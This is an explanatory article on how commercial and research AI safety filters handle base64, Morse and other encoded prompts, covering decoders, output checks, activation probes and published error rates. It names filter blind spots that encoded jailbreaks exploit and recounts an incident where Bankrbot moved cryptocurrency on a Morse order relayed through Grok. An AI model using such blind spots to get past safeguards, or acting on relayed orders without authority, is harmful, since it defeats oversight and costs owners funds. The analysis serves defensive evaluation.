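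Google treats other languages differently from encoded text. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the company tested the main filters in nine languages, including French, Japanese and Korean, and improved its translation of non-English requests in March 2026. So the service translates French but does not decode base64, even though base64 follows an exact public rule and French is ambiguous. The likely reason is that many more customers write in French than in base64. The release notes up to October 2026 list many changes meant to reduce false positives, but none that adds decoding.

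Even a classifier trained to judge meaning can't judge text it can't decode. Filters have to be fast and cheap to run, so they are often much smaller than the models they protect, and small models are bad at decoding base64. A filter may therefore find nothing objectionable in a string that the larger model can interpret.

### Decoding before classification

The obvious remedy is to decode the text first. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a small filter that looks for base64 in a prompt, replaces it with the plaintext and adds the word "DECODED". A 33-million-parameter language model then turns the result into a vector *x* of 384 numbers, and a classifier converts this into a probability of harm. In the simplest version, the probability is

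*p* = 1 / ( 1 + e<sup>−( *w* · *x* + *b* )</sup> )

where *w* and *b* are a learned list of weights and a constant, as in a linear probe. By default, the filter blocks the prompt if *p* is at least 0.25.

The filter caught 7% of 100 harmful base64 prompts without the decoding step and 100% with it. Decoding added less than 0.1 milliseconds to a total of about 38 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues say the filter missed most of the prompts without decoding because encoded prompts look much like harmless text to the small language model.

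These figures cover only harmful prompts, so the perfect score doesn't show that the filter responded to the decoded content. If the word "DECODED" appeared mainly in harmful examples in the classifier's training data, the word alone could have raised the classifier's score. Running harmless base64 questions through the same steps would show whether it did.

Base64 is also hard to distinguish from ordinary text. Ahmed and colleagues publish a rule that looks for any four consecutive characters from the base64 alphabet, which includes every letter. Taken literally, it would match the first four letters of "water". Decoding `wate` gives the bytes C1, AB and 5E, which aren't valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding on the web, so a practical decoder also has to check that its output is readable.

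Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises against trying to detect and decode every variation of encoded text. It argues that this would be slow and would produce false positives on product codes, technical documents and programming examples. The October 2025 blog post that gives this advice, *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, names base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse as encodings that attackers use.

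False positives seem to be a stronger objection to blocking encoded-looking text than to decoding it. If a product code decodes to gibberish, the filter can discard the result. The objection about coverage is harder to answer, because a decoder handles only the encodings its developers thought to include.

### Checking the reply

AWS instead recommends letting encoded input reach the model and checking the model's output. If the model answers a base64 question with "Helsinki", an output filter can check that answer without decoding the question. The same filter therefore covers every input encoding, including ones its developers have never heard of, as long as the reply is readable.

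For this reason, AWS adds a filter that blocks requests for encoded replies. Microsoft has a similar filter in Prompt Shields, its service for detecting attempts to manipulate a model. It gives "I want us to only talk in URL encoding" as an example of an attack. This request is in plain English, so a filter can recognise it without decoding anything. It is also harmless in itself, and someone practising Morse might ask a chatbot for something similar.

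AWS customers who want stricter rules can ban encoded text from requests and replies. AWS gives one sample rule for encoded text in general and another for Morse. Both are designed to filter text by its form rather than its meaning, and AWS suggests them only where encoded content would be an unacceptable risk.

Some replies, such as "the second one", are hard to judge without the request. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for replies, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a classifier given only the reply could miss harm that depended on the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then keeps checking the reply in context as the model writes it.

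The researchers invited people to look for weaknesses in both systems. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Because testers found only two in the exchange classifier, the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues don't think a classifier needs to see the request to judge a base64 reply, since a classifier that knows base64 can read the reply on its own. They also mention in passing "ciphers that input classifiers are trained to block". This could mean that the classifiers learned to block harmful requests written in cipher, or that they learned to block ciphers in general. If the training data contained few harmless examples in cipher, the classifiers could have learned to react to the cipher itself, even if nobody intended it.

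### Reading the model's activations

A small filter may fail to decode text that a large model can decode. A probe avoids this problem because it works on the large model's own activations. If the model has decoded a request, the probe may be able to detect the decoded content, although a probe trained on plain text doesn't always do so.

Anthropic's newer system starts with a linear probe on all layers of the protected model. It scores every exchange, and when the score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is a weighted sum of the two:

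*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

As an invented example, suppose the system blocks any input with a positive final score, and a harmless base64 file gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The weighted sum is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, so the file passes because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. If the model can decode a harmful request that the classifier can't, the scores might be 4 and −1. The weighted sum is then (0.55 × 4) − (0.45 × 1) = 1.75, and the system blocks the request mainly because of the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is why combining the probe with a classifier helped.

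Probes also need very little compute. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic ran the combined system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

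Google has also put probes into its public Gemini services. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the paper use activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and examine only the input. The table compares the selected probe with a text classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash.

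| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security, wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful requests altered by known techniques, missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Harmful requests disguised by another model, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

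The probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the known techniques and much worse on the new disguises. An encoding is also a fixed way of altering text, but the table doesn't list results for each technique, so we can't tell how the probe would handle base64. Kramár and colleagues cite the CIFR benchmark, which has no harmless ciphertext, as evidence that probes defend against ciphers better than language models do.

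How a probe combines its token scores could matter for encoded text, which often spreads a short request over many tokens. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, so a probe that averages all the scores would not flag the prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would give it a score of 5. In Google's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts, while the selected probe, which uses a weighted version of the ten-token method, missed 3%. However, one probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts.

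Probes can also detect a text's form rather than its meaning. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect encoding from the activations of AI agents. An alarm from such a probe would show that the model represents the text as encoded, but not whether it represents what the text means.

### Which providers name encoding as an attack

| System | Does the provider name encoding as a type of attack? | What the provider describes |
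|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Yes, as "Encoding Attacks", in both prompts and documents | Detecting the use of encodings to get around a system's rules |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, as an "encoding-based attack" | Checking replies, blocking requests for encoded replies, and an optional ban |
| Google Model Armor | No | Encoded content is on the list of things it doesn't inspect |
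| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | Only as part of a wider type, disguised output | Checking replies together with requests, and training input classifiers to block ciphers |
| Google's probes for Gemini | No | Scoring activations for signs of cyber misuse |

Microsoft's category includes ciphers and character transformations, but also "generation styles" and "other natural language variations". It covers only attempts to circumvent the system's rules, so by this definition a harmless question in base64 is not an attack. Microsoft publishes no figures on whether the classifier behind Prompt Shields makes the same distinction.

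### Plain or encoded, harmless or harmful

The table shows how form-based and content-based filters differ in four simple cases. It assumes that the content-based filter works perfectly on plain English but can't decode anything.

| Message | Form-based filter | Content-based filter that can't decode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | Passes | Passes |
| Harmful, plain | Passes | Blocks |
| Harmless, encoded | Blocks | Passes |
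| Harmful, encoded | Blocks | Passes |

Neither filter's decision on encoded text depends on whether the message is harmful. The form-based filter blocks all encoded text, including harmless base64 files such as a small image pasted into a web page's code. The content-based filter passes whatever it can't read. Blocking whatever either filter flags would stop every harmful message in the table, but also every harmless encoded one.

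How many harmless messages a form-based filter blocks depends on how people use encodings. If a provider receives 1,000 encoded messages a day and ten are harmful, the filter blocks all ten but also the 990 harmless ones, so only 1% of its blocks are correct.

People send harmful messages in these forms. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reported that researchers had used encrypted content to get past both chatbots' safeguards.

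To tell the two encoded cases apart, some part of the system has to recover the meaning. That could be a decoder in front of a classifier, a classifier that can read the encoding, or the model itself, with a filter checking its activations or its reply. AWS relies on the model, which works as long as the model decodes the text correctly. If the model misreads a harmful request and gives a harmless reply, such as a recipe for tomato sauce, the output filter correctly passes the reply, but the harmful request goes undetected.

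### What the published error rates cover

Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud give no detection or false-positive rates for encoded text in their documentation of these filters. Google Cloud describes the risk of false positives only in words, from "very low" at Model Armor's least sensitive setting to "high" at its most sensitive. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues break down their main results by encoding.

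A filter can have a low overall block rate and still block every message of a rare kind. If one message in 10,000 is harmless and encoded, blocking all such messages adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% is therefore consistent with anything from almost no false positives on base64 to a great many.

The nearest published measurements come from tests of filters that look for hidden instructions in the data that AI agents process. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such filters on harmless results from software tools. These results weren't encoded, but they are often lists of names and values and don't look like ordinary prose. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the filter. One filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool results in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. Some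 of the filters would flag a message confirming a password change.

False positives add up when an agent uses several tools. A false positive rate of 30.1% on individual tool results would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. This is close to what we would expect if each task involved three results and the errors were independent, since a 30% rate would then stop 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of tasks.

A filter's false positive rate on ordinary text didn't predict its rate on tool results, which suggests that it wouldn't predict how the filter handles base64 either. But some filters did very well on both benchmarks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% of results in one and 0.7% in the other, so a filter can evidently tolerate unusual-looking text.

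*MIRAGE* reports no false alarms on 1,489 harmless replies, which puts the true rate on such text below about 0.25%. But the test used ordinary text, and the paper cautions that the result isn't a tight limit for text that resembles an encoding. Serial numbers and lines of code would be a harder test for a detector of encodings than plain English.

*Base64Bench* excluded three Claude models because of refusals and output-filter blocks, which suggests that even harmless encoded text can trigger both. The benchmark doesn't give a rate for each cause, so it can't be used to measure how often the filters block such text.

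A provider could test its filters without much difficulty by encoding each of a set of ordinary questions in Morse, base64 and ROT13 and publishing the share that the filters block. Adding a matched set of harmful questions in the same encodings would show whether the filters can distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

### A block or a refusal

A user who sends a chatbot a base64 question and gets "I can't help with that" usually can't tell whether the model wrote the reply or a filter blocked the message and the application displayed a prepared reply. Google Cloud says the wording after a block depends on the application, and gives the example "I cannot generate content of that nature." AWS lets customers write their own message and use the same one for blocked requests and blocked replies.

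Developers can see more of the filter's response than users can. With each request, Prompt Shields returns `detected`, which is true if the filter recognised an attack, and `filtered`, which is true if it blocked the request. The filter can recognise an attack and still let the request through, in which case only `detected` is true.

The source of a block determines what it reveals about the model:

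- An input filter that works on text stops the message before the model processes it. The block shows nothing about how the model would have represented the message.
- An output filter acts on something the model wrote. A block suggests that the model didn't refuse, and perhaps that it understood an encoded request well enough to answer it.
- A probe reacts to the model's activations, so a block does show that they contained something the probe was sensitive to. This could be harmful content, a related topic or just the look of encoded text.

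A refusal might mean that the model recognised harm in a base64 request. A block by an output filter suggests nearly the opposite, because the model had already produced something objectionable. The two can look the same to the user.

Researchers who study refusal can avoid the problem by running open-weight models themselves, without filters. For hosted models, they can sometimes set a filter to flag text without blocking it. AWS calls this setting "Detect (no action)", Google Cloud calls it "Inspect only", and Microsoft calls it "annotate". If the model still declines, that filter wasn't responsible, although the provider may run others that customers can't switch off.

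### Decoding a message and acting on it

Microsoft lists encoding among the attacks, but it also uses base64 as a defence. Spotlighting, a feature of Prompt Shields that is off by default, converts outside documents to base64 before the model receives them. The aim is to mark the documents as less trustworthy than the user's words, so that the model doesn't carry out commands hidden in them. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) explains that this defence relies on recent models being able to read base64 but very unlikely to follow instructions written in it.

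The method makes documents longer and can greatly reduce performance on some tasks, such as answering mathematical questions. Models also sometimes mention the base64 to users who don't know about it. But the method shows that reading an instruction and obeying it are separate steps. A model can decode "Delete the old files" and treat it as part of a document's contents, just as a translator can translate an order without carrying it out.

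An incident in May 2026 shows what can happen when a system doesn't make this distinction. The fullest account available is second-hand, from the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, which relied on a report by BroBible. According to this account, a user of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot, a separate AI system that can move cryptocurrency. The decoded message was an order to transfer 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. Bankrbot carried it out, and the user received tokens worth around $200,000.

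Grok apparently decoded the Morse correctly. Because it wrote out the plaintext, the incident is evidence only of explicit decoding. Translating Morse is a normal request for a chatbot. The costly step came afterwards, when Bankrbot treated Grok's translation as a command from someone entitled to give it. The user had reportedly sent the wallet associated with Grok a membership token that allowed the wallet to make transfers.

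Attack of the Fanboy attributes the success partly to the Morse, which it says hid the request from standard filters. It doesn't name any filter that would have stopped the same request in English. A content-based filter might well have allowed the English version, since an order to transfer tokens isn't hateful or dangerous, and a wallet's owner could send the same words for a good reason.

Bankrbot needed a way to check who was giving the order, such as asking the wallet's owner to confirm any large transfer. That check would work in any language or code. Better decoding would not have solved this problem, because even if Grok had represented the Morse message exactly as it represents the English one, the translation would have been the same and Bankrbot would have received the same order. The message would probably have worked as well in French as it did in Morse.
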